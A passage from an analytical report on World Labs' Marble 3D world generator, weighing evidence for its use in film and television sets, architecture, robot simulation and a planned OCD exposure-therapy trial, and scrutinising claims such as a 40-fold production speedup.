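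Developers can reduce these problems by restricting where players go. In the opening of *The Shadow of the Czar*, the player moves only a short distance down an alley before meeting a cat, then a radio, then a choice of routes. Kane designed the opening this way to keep the story moving, but the design also suits Marble's limits. An open landscape that players can cross in any direction would be much harder to build.

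### What a fixed set gives film-makers

Film-makers who use ordinary video generators often find that a window moves to another wall between shots or the light comes from a different side. In a stored Marble scene, everything stays in place, so a program can calculate where each object belongs in any shot.

For a camera pointing straight ahead, an object's horizontal distance from the centre of the picture is

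x = f X / Z

Here X is how far the object lies to one side of the camera, Z is how far it lies in front, and f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, if the camera slides half a metre to the left, a kettle two metres away moves 250 pixels across the picture (1,000 × 0.5 / 2) and a window six metres away moves only 83. This difference, called parallax, is one of the main cues to depth in a moving shot. If the crew films an actor with the same lens and camera movement, the actor and the kitchen will shift consistently.

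A video generator has no fixed positions to work from, so it might move the window by 83 pixels in one clip and 120 in the next. Some newer models reduce this inconsistency by letting users specify the camera's path. One is Nvidia's SANA-WM, which *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, includes in its survey of world models (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026). But clips generated separately still share no file that would keep them consistent.

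Fixed positions matter even more on an LED stage, where actors perform in front of huge screens. The system tracks the real camera and redraws the background from the camera's position, so a kettle and a window in a kitchen scene shift by different amounts as the camera moves. If the screens played a video, everything in the background would shift together, and the kitchen would look like a flat picture.

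World Labs' *Framing Worlds* (2025) describes two people who used Marble as a set for AI-generated films. Tim Simmons, who runs the YouTube channel Theoretically Media, made a 48-second film about someone who refuses to get out of bed. He explored a space station in Marble and exported stills from angles he liked. He then created the character in Midjourney, placed it in the stills with the image tools Nano Banana and Reve, and animated the results with Google's video model Veo 3. Rik Vasquez, a game animator, joined four Marble scenes into one set for a series of twelve short episodes.

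In Simmons' method, Marble keeps the room consistent only in the stills. Veo generates the movement, so it could still change a wall or a lamp during a shot. Simmons could at least start each shot from the same room, which he couldn't have done by describing the station again each time. To keep the room unchanged throughout a shot, a film-maker would have to render the background from Marble and add a character filmed or animated separately.

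Other tools use Marble for planning. In its World API announcement, World Labs describes Preview, a workspace in which directors turn an image into a 3D environment, look for camera angles and save "production-ready 4K stills". That description is probably overstated. A 4K picture is 3,840 pixels wide, so a shot with a 90-degree field of view has about 43 pixels per degree. Marble's panoramas have about seven, so Marble or another program has to generate the missing detail.

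Fine detail matters less in previsualisation, where a crew plans its shots using rough versions of scenes that the audience never sees. Beier (2026), in *Image Blaster turns images into Splats*, describes a previsualisation tool called image-blaster, which uses Claude and Marble to turn a single image into a splat scene and can add meshes and audio. A director could use the scene to see whether a camera fits between a table and a hearth, as long as the crew checks the distance before building the real set.

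Fast generation can also help when filming on a stage. World Labs reports that in a trial with VIVE Mars, HTC's virtual production system, creators generated and filmed more than ten environments in one afternoon without any 3D modeling. World Labs considers the results good enough for cinematic or social media content, though quality standards vary widely across those uses.

#### Crime scenes for television

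The most demanding film or television use that World Labs has described is *Harlan Coben's Final Twist*, a series on CBS and Paramount+ about real criminal investigations. The production company Promise had to recreate ten crime scenes that no longer existed. World Labs' *From Archive to Production* (2026) explains that the team often had only a few old photographs, some dark, blurry or taken from a single viewpoint.

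Promise restored the photographs with AI, then used Marble to make 3D scenes from them. Artists filled in missing areas, corrected inconsistencies, and improved the shapes, materials and textures. The crew displayed each scene on a 16K LED stage, where Coben, the series' host, could walk around and talk in front of it.

This is good evidence that Marble can contribute to professional television, partly because World Labs admits how much Marble's output needed fixing, calling the scenes "the starting point, not the finished product". World Labs says artists could begin refining the scenes much earlier than usual, but it gives no hours or costs, so the size of the saving is unknown.

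World Labs also says that Marble preserved the spatial relationships of the original places. That is doubtful for a room known from one photograph, because nobody can check the distances, and Tencent found that Marble often changed things that the input picture showed clearly. The director also asked for night scenes that went well beyond what the photographs contained. Unlike viewers of a fantasy film, viewers of a programme about real crimes might have reason to care which parts of a scene Marble invented, but they can't tell by looking.

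### The claim that Sony worked 40 times faster

Woodbridge and O'Hare write that Sony Pictures began using Marble in virtual production, and that the team publicly described it as 40 times faster than the traditional workflow. They cite a LinkedIn post. The figure seems to come from the making of World Labs' own launch video.

On Lenny's Podcast (2025), around the time of Marble's release, Li said that World Labs had collaborated with Sony on the video and that the artists and directors "were saying, this has cut our production time by 40X". When the host, Lenny Rachitsky, questioned the number, Li replied that it had to be true because they had only one month for the project and many things to shoot.

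The Sony connection is Pixomondo, the visual effects company that worked on the video. Sony Pictures Entertainment bought Pixomondo in 2022, according to SHOOTonline. The remark therefore came from people making an advertisement for Marble, and Li, who was selling Marble, passed it on, so it is very weak evidence of how Sony Pictures makes its films.

World Labs' *Bringing Marble to Life* (2025) describes the making of the video, which follows a girl through imaginary places, including a desert under mirrored clouds. Over a few weeks, the team created hundreds of worlds in Marble and chose among them. Pixomondo put the splats into Unreal Engine, adjusted their scale, depth and lighting, and displayed them on an LED stage. World Labs says that modelling and texturing that would normally take weeks "unfolded in days". The account doesn't include the figure of 40. Going from four weeks to four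 days, for example, would be a sevenfold improvement.

The 40-fold speedup doesn't seem to have been measured. World Labs hasn't published start and finish times or a comparable video made without Marble, and it hasn't said which part of the work became 40 times faster. Li's answer gives only a one-month deadline, which shows how long the project took but not how long it would have taken without Marble. If the figure applied to the whole production, the video would otherwise have taken 40 months, which is implausible for a short marketing video.

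The 40-fold figure is more believable for building a single environment than for a whole production. Woodbridge and O'Hare say building an environment used to take four people a fortnight, or about 80 working hours each. A fortieth of that is two hours each, which is enough time to generate several worlds in Marble, choose one and import it into Unreal. But the crew still has to light the stage, rehearse and film. Suppose that building environments takes ten weeks of a 20-week production. Making that part 40 times faster cuts it to a quarter of a week, but the whole production still takes 10.25 weeks, so it is only about twice as fast.

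Woodbridge and O'Hare make a broader claim, that the cost of having a place to film in has fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. Woodbridge's opinion deserves some weight, since his studio, DreamLab, has used Marble since October 2025. However, DreamLab was a partner in Marble's private test, and the book supports the claim with an imagined job, a Mediterranean market square at dusk, instead of real invoices. A producer deciding whether to use Marble would learn more from one real scene with a record of everyone's hours, including those spent on repairs.

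### Architecture and interiors

Architects often have to explain a building to clients who can't read plans. Fenestra, a web-based workspace for architects, uses the World API to turn sketches and images into worlds that designers and clients can walk through together. World Labs presents these walkthroughs as part of the design process. An architect could show a client two versions of a reading room in the first meeting, before anyone has built a detailed model.

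World Labs also names Interior AI, which offers similar visualisations to consumers, and xFigura, which adds Marble to a design tool where architects link operations in a diagram. Autodesk, a large maker of software for architects, has invested in World Labs. In the announcement, the architecture firm SHoP predicts that the technology "will drastically reduce the communication gap" between designers and clients. World Labs doesn't report how many clients have used these tools, or whether they understood a design better afterwards.

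The main risk is that clients will mistake details that Marble added for part of the architect's design. Given a sketch of the front of a house, Marble might add a terrace at the back, and a client could easily get attached to it before learning that the site has no room for one. An architect can avoid this by showing clients only the parts that are in the sketch, or by laying out the main rooms in Chisel first. Anything that depends on exact measurements still needs an ordinary architectural model.

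### Objections from people who make games and films

In the Game Developers Conference's annual survey, *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), 52% of respondents thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the game industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Only 7% thought the impact was positive. Visual and technical artists were the most negative, at 64%, followed by designers and writers at 63% and programmers at 59%.

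More than 2,300 people answered, just over half of them in the United States, according to 80 Level's *GDC Survey* (2026). They included marketers, executives and investors as well as developers. The question was about the effect of generative AI, including chatbots and coding assistants, on the industry as a whole, so the answers are weak evidence about 3D world generators in particular. Someone who finds AI useful at work could also still think it is bad for the industry.

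Comparisons between years also need care because GDC rethought the survey for 2026 to represent more of the industry, as project leader Beth Elderkin explains in GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views, unionization*. A change in who answered could account for part of the rise. It might also have hidden part of it, because people outside game studios use AI more. TechSpot (2026) puts the share using it at work at 36% overall, 30% at studios, and 58% at publishers, support teams and marketing firms.

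GDC asked what people used AI tools for, and Wccftech reports the figures for the less common uses. Since 81% named research or brainstorming but only 36% used AI at work, the percentages must refer to AI users. The last column of the table gives the approximate shares of everyone surveyed.

| Use of generative AI | Share of AI users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
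| Daily tasks such as email | 47% | 17% |
| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Generating assets | 19% | 7% |
| Procedural generation | 10% | 4% |
| Features that players see | 5% | 2% |

Marble belongs mainly under prototyping and asset generation. Only about one in 14 respondents to the GDC survey used any AI tool to generate assets, so projects like ICARE were probably still unusual at the time.

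#### Jobs

One person doing the work of a team, as Kane described, is good for Kane but might be unwelcome to the rest of the team. One GDC respondent said they would rather "quit the industry than use generative AI". Another called AI theft but said they had to use it or lose their job.

On Lenny's Podcast, Li predicted that AI would affect jobs, but argued that everyone has a role in AI and that no technology should take away human dignity. Li advised young artists to "embrace Marble" as a tool, because the way they tell their stories is unique. This advice is reasonable for someone who wants to direct a film, but less helpful to an environment artist whose job is to model the film's streets, because Marble does that work.

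A better reply is that Marble makes some projects possible that nobody would have paid for otherwise. An executive at a small independent studio told GDC that AI let the team achieve more than it otherwise could. If Kane could never have afforded a team of modellers, no modeller lost a job because of *The Shadow of the Czar*. The argument is much weaker for a large studio that already employs modellers. Promise kept artists on its crime scenes, but World Labs doesn't say whether Marble reduced the number needed.

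#### Quality

Players have objected to AI-generated pictures in several established game series. Woodbridge and O'Hare mention *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* and *Anno 117*, whose publisher said its review had missed an AI placeholder. They think fans saw such pictures as a way to cut costs.

Woodbridge and O'Hare think audiences have reacted less harshly to AI that helps build a game's worlds and systems. They may be right, but their examples are mostly new tools and research systems, which players have had little chance to judge. A generated world could provoke the same complaints if players notice melted-looking furniture or unreadable lettering. Studios usually answer that people direct and repair what the AI produces, as Promise's artists did. This work protects quality but takes up some of the time that Marble saved.

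#### Training data

Many artists object to companies training AI on their work without permission or payment. When the British government consulted the public on copyright and AI, it received more than 11,500 responses. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that 88% of those who answered through its online portal wanted AI companies to license work in all cases. Another 3% supported the government's preferred approach, which would have let companies use work unless the owner opted out. People with a stake in the issue were the most likely to respond, so 88% isn't an estimate of what all British artists think. In an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 69% worried about companies training AI on their work without consent, but 86% used creative AI themselves.

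AI companies have replied that licensing isn't practical for the amount of data they need. In response, Woodbridge and O'Hare cite models whose makers say they trained on licensed material, including Adobe's Firefly and Moonvalley's video model Marey. They concede that some of these claims may not be true, and that Firefly drew criticism because its training data included AI-generated images. The examples show that licensing can work for pictures and video, but not whether a company could license enough material to train a 3D world generator.

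World Labs didn't describe Marble's training data at launch, so artists can't tell whether their work is in it. Woodbridge and O'Hare suggest that studios ask any AI supplier for a written promise to cover copyright claims over what its model generates. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and IBM offer this to business customers for some of their products. Such a promise would protect a studio that puts a Marble world in a game, but it wouldn't compensate an artist whose paintings helped train the model.

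## Robot simulation: what experiments show

Suppose a company wants a robot that can clear the table in any kitchen. The program that turns the robot's camera images into movements, called a policy, usually learns from recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrations all come from one kitchen, the policy may rely on details such as a blue wall behind the sink, and fail when the wall is white. Recording in hundreds of real kitchens would help, but someone would have to find the kitchens, move the robot and reset the table after every attempt.

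A simulator can reset a scene instantly, but someone still has to build the environments. Building one high-quality environment traditionally takes weeks, according to World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025). World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025), a case study with the simulation company Lightwheel, argues that testing now limits progress in robotics more than training does, because some failures only appear across thousands of environments.

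People who recommend generated worlds for robotics may mean that the scenes look real, that a robot's score in simulation predicts its score in reality, or that training in simulation improves a real robot. These claims need different evidence. The evidence that Marble's scenes look real is fairly good, since people in the *WorldAct* study rated them 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness. Almost all the evidence on prediction and training comes from one robot-learning paper, *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which supports the claim about training better than the claim about prediction.

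### What a simulator needs besides appearance

A robot that drives through a simulated kitchen needs solid surfaces at the right scale. If the robot has to handle things, the kettle must also be a separate object with a mass and a friction coefficient, and a drawer needs a joint that lets it slide.

Friction shows why a realistic picture isn't enough. A gripper that presses on the kettle from both sides can lift it only if

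2 μ N ≥ m g

Here N is the force from each finger, μ is the friction coefficient between finger and kettle, m is the kettle's mass, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 1.5-kilogram kettle and a μ of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 14.7 newtons. If the kettle is greasy and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum rises to 29.4 newtons. The two kettles may look identical, so a policy trained on the dry one could drop the greasy one.

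Marble doesn't supply masses, friction or joints. Its collider mesh is a single piece, so a simulated robot can bump into a kettle, for example, but can't pick it up.

### Taking a Marble kitchen into Isaac Sim

In a December 2025 tutorial, NVIDIA imports a ready-made Marble kitchen into Isaac Sim, its robot simulator. The user downloads the splats and the collider mesh, then converts the splats to USD, the scene format that Isaac Sim reads.

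Next, the user adds a flat ground plane and moves the kitchen until its floor rests on the plane. To set the scale, the user places a one-metre cube beside the cabinets and stove for comparison. The kitchen in the tutorial had to be doubled in size. Marble's exports have been roughly life-size since January 2026, so newer worlds should need less adjustment.

After adding a light and setting up the ground plane to receive shadows, the user tests the physics with the cube. It rests on the ground plane but passes through the visible kitchen, because splats have no solid surface. The user then imports the collider mesh, rotates it 90 degrees to match the splats, switches on collisions and hides it. Finally, the user adds a wheeled Nova Carter robot and drives it with the keyboard to check that it stops at the counters.

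| What the simulation needs | What Marble supplies | What the user adds |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Splats | Conversion to USD |
| Solid surfaces | Collider mesh | Alignment, collision settings and a flat floor |
| Scale | Approximate since January 2026 | A check against a known length |
| Lighting | Light and shadow fixed in the splats' colours | A light and a surface for new shadows |
| Movable objects | None | Separate models with mass, friction and joints |
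| Robot and task | None | Robot, sensors, controls and a test for success |

NVIDIA says the whole process takes hours, whereas manual modelling often took weeks. The tutorial is good evidence that the files work together, but it doesn't include training a policy or testing a real robot.

The two researchers in World Labs' 2025 robotics case study both used Marble for the surroundings and added robots and other objects separately. Abhishek Joshi used Marble for a static kitchen and imported the robot, pan, boxes, microwave and bin from other tools. He controlled the robot remotely in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and then rendered its movements against the splats. Hang Yin placed two walking robots in a Marble house. Yin also added a robotic arm, conveyor belt and boxes by hand to a Marble warehouse, and had the arm stack bins there.

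World Labs says that Marble reduced the time spent preparing environments by over 90%. This is plausible for the rooms themselves, because Joshi generated several usable worlds in hours, while building one by hand can take weeks. But these are rough estimates, and it is unclear whether the 90% figure includes the time spent adding objects. World Labs also lists "improved sim-to-real transfer" among the results but reports no test on a real robot.

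### Training with variations of a room

Lightwheel uses Marble to make what Stanford researchers called digital cousins, environments that resemble a real place and have a plausible structure but aren't exact copies, which are called digital twins. For a robot that has to work in any kitchen, a cousin with the sink on the wrong side may be just as useful as a twin. World Labs reports that Marble can make a cousin from a single 360-degree photo. The case study has no measured scores, but Lu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lightwheel, tested the idea on real robots.

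The WorldComposer system starts with a panorama of a real room, which Marble turns into splats and a collider mesh. The tabletop is at first too rough for objects to rest on it steadily, so the software finds the table in rendered views, fits a flat plane to it, and smooths the mesh until its height varies by no more than a centimetre. Printed markers help line up the simulated camera, robot and table with the real ones.

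The objects come from other sources. An AI model reconstructs rigid ones, such as cups, from pictures. For microwaves and cloth, the software picks the closest match from a library, because generated models often lack working joints or realistic physical properties.

To make a scene cousin, a language model writes an instruction to restyle the room, for example as an industrial loft in evening light, without moving the table. Marble generates the new version, and the software rejects it if the table is unusable or the room looks too much like the original. Object cousins replace the cup or microwave with another from the library, which doesn't require Marble. Scripted movements then produce the demonstrations, at about 0.6 minutes each.

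Lu and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy, a standard method for learning from demonstrations, and tested it on a pair of inexpensive robot arms. The tasks were setting out tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. For each task, each policy had 20 real attempts with a new scene and 20 with new objects, so each percentage below is an average over 60 attempts across the three tasks.

| Demonstrations used for training | Success in new scenes | Success with new objects |
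|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 from the digital twin | 33% | 25% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 from the twin | 33% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real, 50 with scene cousins | 53% | 38% |
| 50 real, 50 with object cousins | 40% | 45% |
| 50 real, 50 with both kinds of cousin | 55% | 48% |

Training only in the twin worked about as well as training on the same number of real demonstrations. This is the best evidence so far that a real robot can learn something useful from a Marble scene with the added objects and physics. But both policies did poorly, failing in about two-thirds of their attempts in new scenes.

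Variation helped more than an accurate copy. Replacing half of the 100 real demonstrations with ones from the twin gave no improvement, while replacing half with ones from both kinds of cousin raised success in new scenes from 22 to 33 out of 60 attempts. If the two sets of training data were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

Marble's own contribution is smaller and less certain. With scene cousins, the part that Marble generates, 32 of 60 attempts succeeded, compared with 29 when only the lighting and textures were randomised. A difference of three could easily be luck. The cousins also included some random lighting and textures, so generating whole new rooms may have added little to that much simpler method.

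Another experiment makes a better case for generated rooms. Lu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed and changed only how many scene variants they came from. The robot succeeded in 40% of attempts in new scenes with one variant, 53% with five, and 62% with ten. These results suggest that a policy benefits from seeing many rooms, which Marble is good at making.

Lu and colleagues also adapted two systems, GSWorld and DISCOVERSE, that rebuild a real scene from photographs without inventing anything. Combined with 50 real demonstrations, these scored 38% and 40% in new scenes, compared with 33% for Marble's twin. The differences could be due to chance, but they are no evidence that Marble makes better copies.

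*GASE* (2026), which describes a system for rebuilding rooms from panoramic video, argues that scenes generated from a single image often differ too much from reality for robots to learn well in them. Policies trained in simulation, in a scene rebuilt with this system, succeeded in 60 to 73% of real attempts on three tasks, compared with 67 to 73% for policies trained on real data. WorldComposer was tested with different robots and tasks, so its results can't be compared directly with these. Still, the figures show that a team with one fixed workplace can do well by scanning it carefully. Marble is more useful to a team that doesn't know where its robot will work.

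WorldComposer also takes longer than Marble's advertised speed suggests. Capturing and calibrating a real setup takes a person about 30 minutes, and the team reports that generating each scene takes another 30, compared with World Labs' estimate of about five. One twin and ten scene cousins would therefore take about six hours, not counting the time to smooth tables, but that is still quick compared with visiting ten more kitchens.

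### Predicting real scores from simulated ones

A company with 20 versions of a policy would like to test them all in simulation and put only the best few on a real robot. Researchers often measure whether this would work with the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r = Σ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √( Σ (R_i − R̄)² × Σ (S_i − S̄)² )

R_i is the real score of policy i, S_i is its simulated score, and the bars mark averages. An r of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no straight-line trend. If three policies succeed in 20, 40 and 60% of real attempts and score 60, 70 and 80% in simulation, r is 1 even though every simulated score is too high. Someone could still use the simulation to choose the best policy, but would be badly misled about whether it was ready to sell.

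Lu and colleagues report a correlation (r) of 0.91 for WorldComposer. The table shows their detailed results averaged over the three tasks, with the simulated success rate before the real one.

| Learning method | Familiar setting | New scene | New object | New scene and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 77%, 70% | 49%, 28% | 39%, 37% | 18%, 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 62%, 60% | 55%, 33% | 31%, 27% | 24%, 15% |
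| SmolVLA | 77%, 80% | 72%, 72% | 47%, 55% | 41%, 45% |
| π0 | 84%, 87% | 78%, 82% | 55%, 70% | 52%, 68% |

The simulated rankings match the real ones in every column, except for a simulated tie in the familiar setting. Individual simulated scores are less reliable. With both a new scene and a new garment, SmolVLA folded the cloth in 38% of simulated attempts but only 5% of real ones.

A bigger problem is that the simulated and real scores belong to different policies. The policies tested in simulation had learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task, while those tested on the real robot had learned from 50 human ones. The correlation therefore shows that methods that learn well in one setting tend to learn well in the other. It is much weaker evidence that a company could predict how its trained robot will behave in a real kitchen by testing it in a Marble one.

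Lu and colleagues' navigation test comes closer to that use. They joined several Marble rooms into a copy of a real multi-room space and ran the same navigation program in both. The program found its target in 12 of 20 simulated attempts and 10 of 20 real ones, and its simulated and real paths differed by less than 0.3 metres on average. This is encouraging for robots that move without touching much, but 20 attempts is a small sample. The team also had to take extra panoramas at the doorways, partly because Marble's geometry often had errors away from the centre of each panorama.

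#### PolaRiS, a stronger test without Marble

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction claim more directly, without using Marble. The team filmed each real scene for two to five minutes, fitted flat splats to the video, and extracted a mesh for Isaac Sim. They generated the movable objects with a separate model, TRELLIS. A new environment took less than 20 minutes of human effort and usually less than an hour in total.

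The general-purpose policies followed written instructions, such as to put scissors into a container. Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real environments, then ran each policy 50 times in every copy and 20 times in the real place. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.9, and the lowest for any one environment was 0.81. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark that uses real robots. But the team compared only a handful of policies, so one unusual score could change these figures a lot.

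At first the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, even though the images were realistic. Jain and colleagues had to give each policy a short round of extra training that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. The demonstrations taught no new tasks, but they adapted the policies to small visual differences such as missing shadows between objects. A team that tests an existing policy in a Marble kitchen without this training may therefore get misleading scores.

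To find the cause, the team replaced one part of the real setup with simulation at a time. Success didn't fall when a policy received real camera images while the robot followed simulated movements, but it fell by about 25% when the robot moved normally and the policy received simulated images. Appearance was therefore the main obstacle for these tasks, which favors Marble because appearance is its strength. But all six tasks used mostly rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues warn that simulators still handle soft objects and complex contact poorly.

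Jain and colleagues also tried a video model that generates what the robot would see as it moves, with no physics engine. The model often invented things when the robot touched an object, and it ranked some policies in the wrong order. For now, this supports World Labs' argument for using stored 3D scenes when a robot has to handle objects.

Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* explains why a robotics developer might use simulation for testing before using it for training. Genesis AI found that it could collect enough real training data in the short term. Simulated training also needs tasks, rewards and a mix of situations that match the robot's future work, while testing can reveal the simulator's errors before anyone trains on them. By that reasoning, Lu and colleagues' training result is the more ambitious of their two findings, though its numbers are modest.

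### SceniX and World Labs' July 2026 study

On 21 July 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had acquired SceniX, a robotics company, but did not give the price. SceniX had been working on simulations of how particular objects move when a particular robot handles them, which Marble lacks. Yunzhu Li, a co-author of a 2025 paper on testing robot policies with soft objects in splat simulations, was one of the people who discussed the purchase publicly with Fei-Fei Li.

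A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented SceniX's work. SceniX records a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations, and rebuilds it as a simulation. To check the simulation, it runs the same sequence of robot actions there and in reality, and compares how the objects respond. It then varies the objects, clutter, lighting, physical properties and camera position to produce training data.

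| Task | Robot | What World Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a box with two arms | ALOHA | Worked on the real robot, also under changed lighting |
| Routing a power cord around a refrigerator | RB-Y1 | One hour without intervention |
| Routing, plugging in and unplugging cables | YAM | One hour without intervention |
| Moving test tubes | Flexiv | One hour without intervention |
| Picking single markers from clutter | xArm | One hour without intervention |
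| Picking single pencils from clutter | xArm | One hour without intervention |
| Inserting an elastic cable | ALOHA | Simulation and reality matched when replaying the same actions |
| Handing a cube from one arm to the other | ALOHA | Simulated scores predicted real ones |

World Labs says the policies in the first six rows trained with "zero real-world training data", which seems to mean that no real recordings went directly into training them. Real demonstrations still went into building the simulations, so a customer with a new task would have to record something first.

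The tasks are impressive, since cables bend in ways that are hard to simulate and test tubes leave little room for error. The hour-long runs are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A robot that fails at random times, once an hour on average, would get through about 37% of hours without failing. World Labs doesn't give the number of completed cycles or say whether each run was the first attempt. It also didn't report how policies trained on real data performed on the same tasks, so the study can't show whether training in simulation gave better results, worse results, or similar results for less money.

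#### The cube test

For the cube handover, World Labs ran each saved version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the real robot. Half of the attempts used cube positions within the training range, and half used positions outside it. World Labs reports that, across different policy designs, the versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality, and that the regions of success and failure were similar in both. It charts the scores but does not state success rates or a correlation coefficient.

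This design is better than the one behind Lu and colleagues' 0.91 because the same policies ran in simulation and on real robots. But with 50 real attempts per condition, a measured success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 simulated attempts. Fifty attempts are easily enough to distinguish a good version from a bad one, but not two versions that differ by five points. The test also covers only one rigid object. World Labs concludes that "any robotics team can now use" the system to choose which policies to test on hardware, but the results don't show whether this holds for robots that handle flexible objects such as cables.

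Marble's role in the study is unknown. World Labs says the system combines environments "generated by world models" with robot simulation, but it never names Marble, and SceniX had been part of the company for only a week. The study is evidence for SceniX's method but can't be counted as a test of Marble.

### Atlas's robot demonstrations

The robot demonstrations that followed in September 2026 used Marble's successor. *Atlas* (2026) shows two large spaces that World Labs filmed with a phone. The company rebuilt each space in 3D from only 24 frames of video, then simulated several kinds of robot moving through it along different paths.

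In NVIDIA's Isaac Sim tutorial, the simulated camera shows Marble's stored splats. In the Atlas demonstrations, the model instead generates the colour image and depth reading that the robot's sensors would record at each position. This could avoid the broken-up surfaces that splats show at close range. But a generated image might include a box that isn't there, and a policy could learn to steer around it.

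Twenty-four frames also leave gaps in a large space. World Labs says Atlas fills in regions no camera saw and invents less when it gets more pictures. An invented side corridor would do little harm in general training, where variety is useful, but it would matter much more to a company planning routes through its own building. World Labs doesn't report driving a real robot along the same paths, so the demonstrations don't show how closely the simulated views match the real ones.

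World Labs also shows robots handling rigid, jointed and soft objects in simulations that Atlas "aids in building" from a few recordings. The company doesn't say which parts Atlas makes and which come from SceniX's tools or a physics engine, and it gives no success rates for any of its robot demonstrations.

The table shows which system built the scenes in each piece of work, and whether anyone used real robots to test the claims about prediction and training.

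| Work | What built the scenes | Compared simulated and real scores | Tested simulated training on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi's and Yin's demonstrations | Marble | No | No |
| Lightwheel's demonstrations | Marble | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Marble, with added objects and physics | Yes, mostly with separately trained policies | Yes |
| Jain and colleagues | Splats fitted to video | Yes | No |
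| *GASE* | Splats fitted to panoramic video | Yes, on a few tasks | Yes |
| World Labs' July study | Unnamed world models and SceniX's system | Yes, for one task | Yes |
| World Labs' September demonstrations | Atlas | No | No |

World Labs announced Atlas five weeks after the July results and described similar simulations, but it hasn't said that Atlas built the July worlds. Lu and colleagues' results don't apply to Atlas, because their rooms came from Marble and a different model could make different mistakes.

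## Science, health and copies of real places

Many scientific uses of a 3D scene depend on the scene matching something real, whereas a robot can learn from an invented kitchen. In its February 2026 funding announcement, World Labs (2026) lists "scientific discovery" among the fields it wants to revolutionise, alongside storytelling, creativity and robotics, but gives no example. The company's showcase page has 17 case studies, including one health project but none on laboratory science, education or heritage. There also appear to be no published studies of Marble in classrooms, museums or laboratories.

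Marble is probably better suited to research on people than on places. Exploring an invented kitchen can't teach researchers about a real one, but a psychologist could use it to study how people react. Marble stores each world as a file, so every participant could visit the same room, and another laboratory could use that room to repeat the experiment.

### Exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder

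The health project concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which affects two to three per cent of people, according to King's College London's *DIVE-OCD* project page. The standard psychological treatment is exposure and response prevention. For example, a patient who fears contamination might touch a dirty sink and then resist the urge to wash. Treatment starts with mild situations and works up to harder ones. Fears vary widely between patients, so a clinic can't keep a suitable room for each patient.

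World Labs' *Immersive Exposure* (2025) describes how researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, working with clinicians there and at King's College London, are exploring the use of Marble to turn short descriptions from therapy into virtual scenes that should provoke a particular patient's anxiety. It reports no patients or results, so it is only a demonstration. According to the case study, the team was preparing a clinical trial.

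The two institutions registered a trial called DIVE-OCD in December 2025. Its entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN (2025), lists a target of 45 adults with moderate to extremely severe OCD, divided at random into three equal groups. One group uses a virtual reality headset to view scenes related to their fears, another views such scenes on a large screen, and the third views neutral scenes in a headset. Everyone has two ordinary sessions with a therapist and five daily sessions with the technology. A clinician checks the scenes beforehand.

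The trial very likely uses Marble, but neither its registry entry nor the abstract of its protocol, *Developing immersive virtual exposures for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, mentions it. The abstract describes generating an image from text and converting it into a Gaussian splat scene, which both Marble and other systems can do.

DIVE-OCD mainly tests whether the method is practical and safe. The researchers count how many patients join, stay and complete their sessions, and they record any harm. They also measure distress, heart rate, skin conductance and motion sickness. They use a standard OCD symptom score to decide who can take part, but the registry doesn't list it as an outcome, so the trial isn't set up to show whether patients' OCD improves. With 15 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only very large differences (about one standard deviation). It also has no group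 that uses hand-built virtual rooms, which would be the natural comparison for generated ones.

The comparison between headset and screen may stem partly from an earlier thesis, *Generative AI and Physiological Sensors for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder Exposure Therapy* (Correia, 2025). One of its supervisors, Alexander Loktyushin, is on the DIVE-OCD team. Correia showed patients flat AI-generated images while measuring their heart activity and skin conductance, and found no statistically significant difference between their responses to images related to their fears and to neutral ones. Patients complained of limited realism, weak immersion and a lack of personalisation. Correia suggests that virtual reality might work better, which is reasonable but still needs testing.

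The registry has no results from DIVE-OCD, which was due to finish on 30 June 2026. A later copy of the entry, ISRCTN's *Developing immersive virtual exposures for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2025), lists the trial as completed with a final enrolment of zero. But both copies give 29 December 2025 as the date of the last edit, a week before the first patient was due to join. The registry probably updated the status automatically when the planned dates passed. The zero probably means that nobody filled in the field, so it is unclear how many patients took part.

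Pyae's study of 24 beginners is the closest thing to psychological evidence on Marble itself. Participants reported only a moderate sense of presence on ordinary computer screens, and those who found Marble easier to use tended to feel more present in its worlds (correlation 0.465, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.73). Therapy patients might avoid some of the difficulty of using Marble because staff would make the worlds for them. Pyae's other main finding, that text controls a world's mood much better than its layout, could be more of a problem. A prompt can easily ask for a filthy sink, but a patient distressed by disorder might need a shelf with eleven straight books and one crooked one, which is much harder to get from words alone.

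### Reconstructing a place and inventing one

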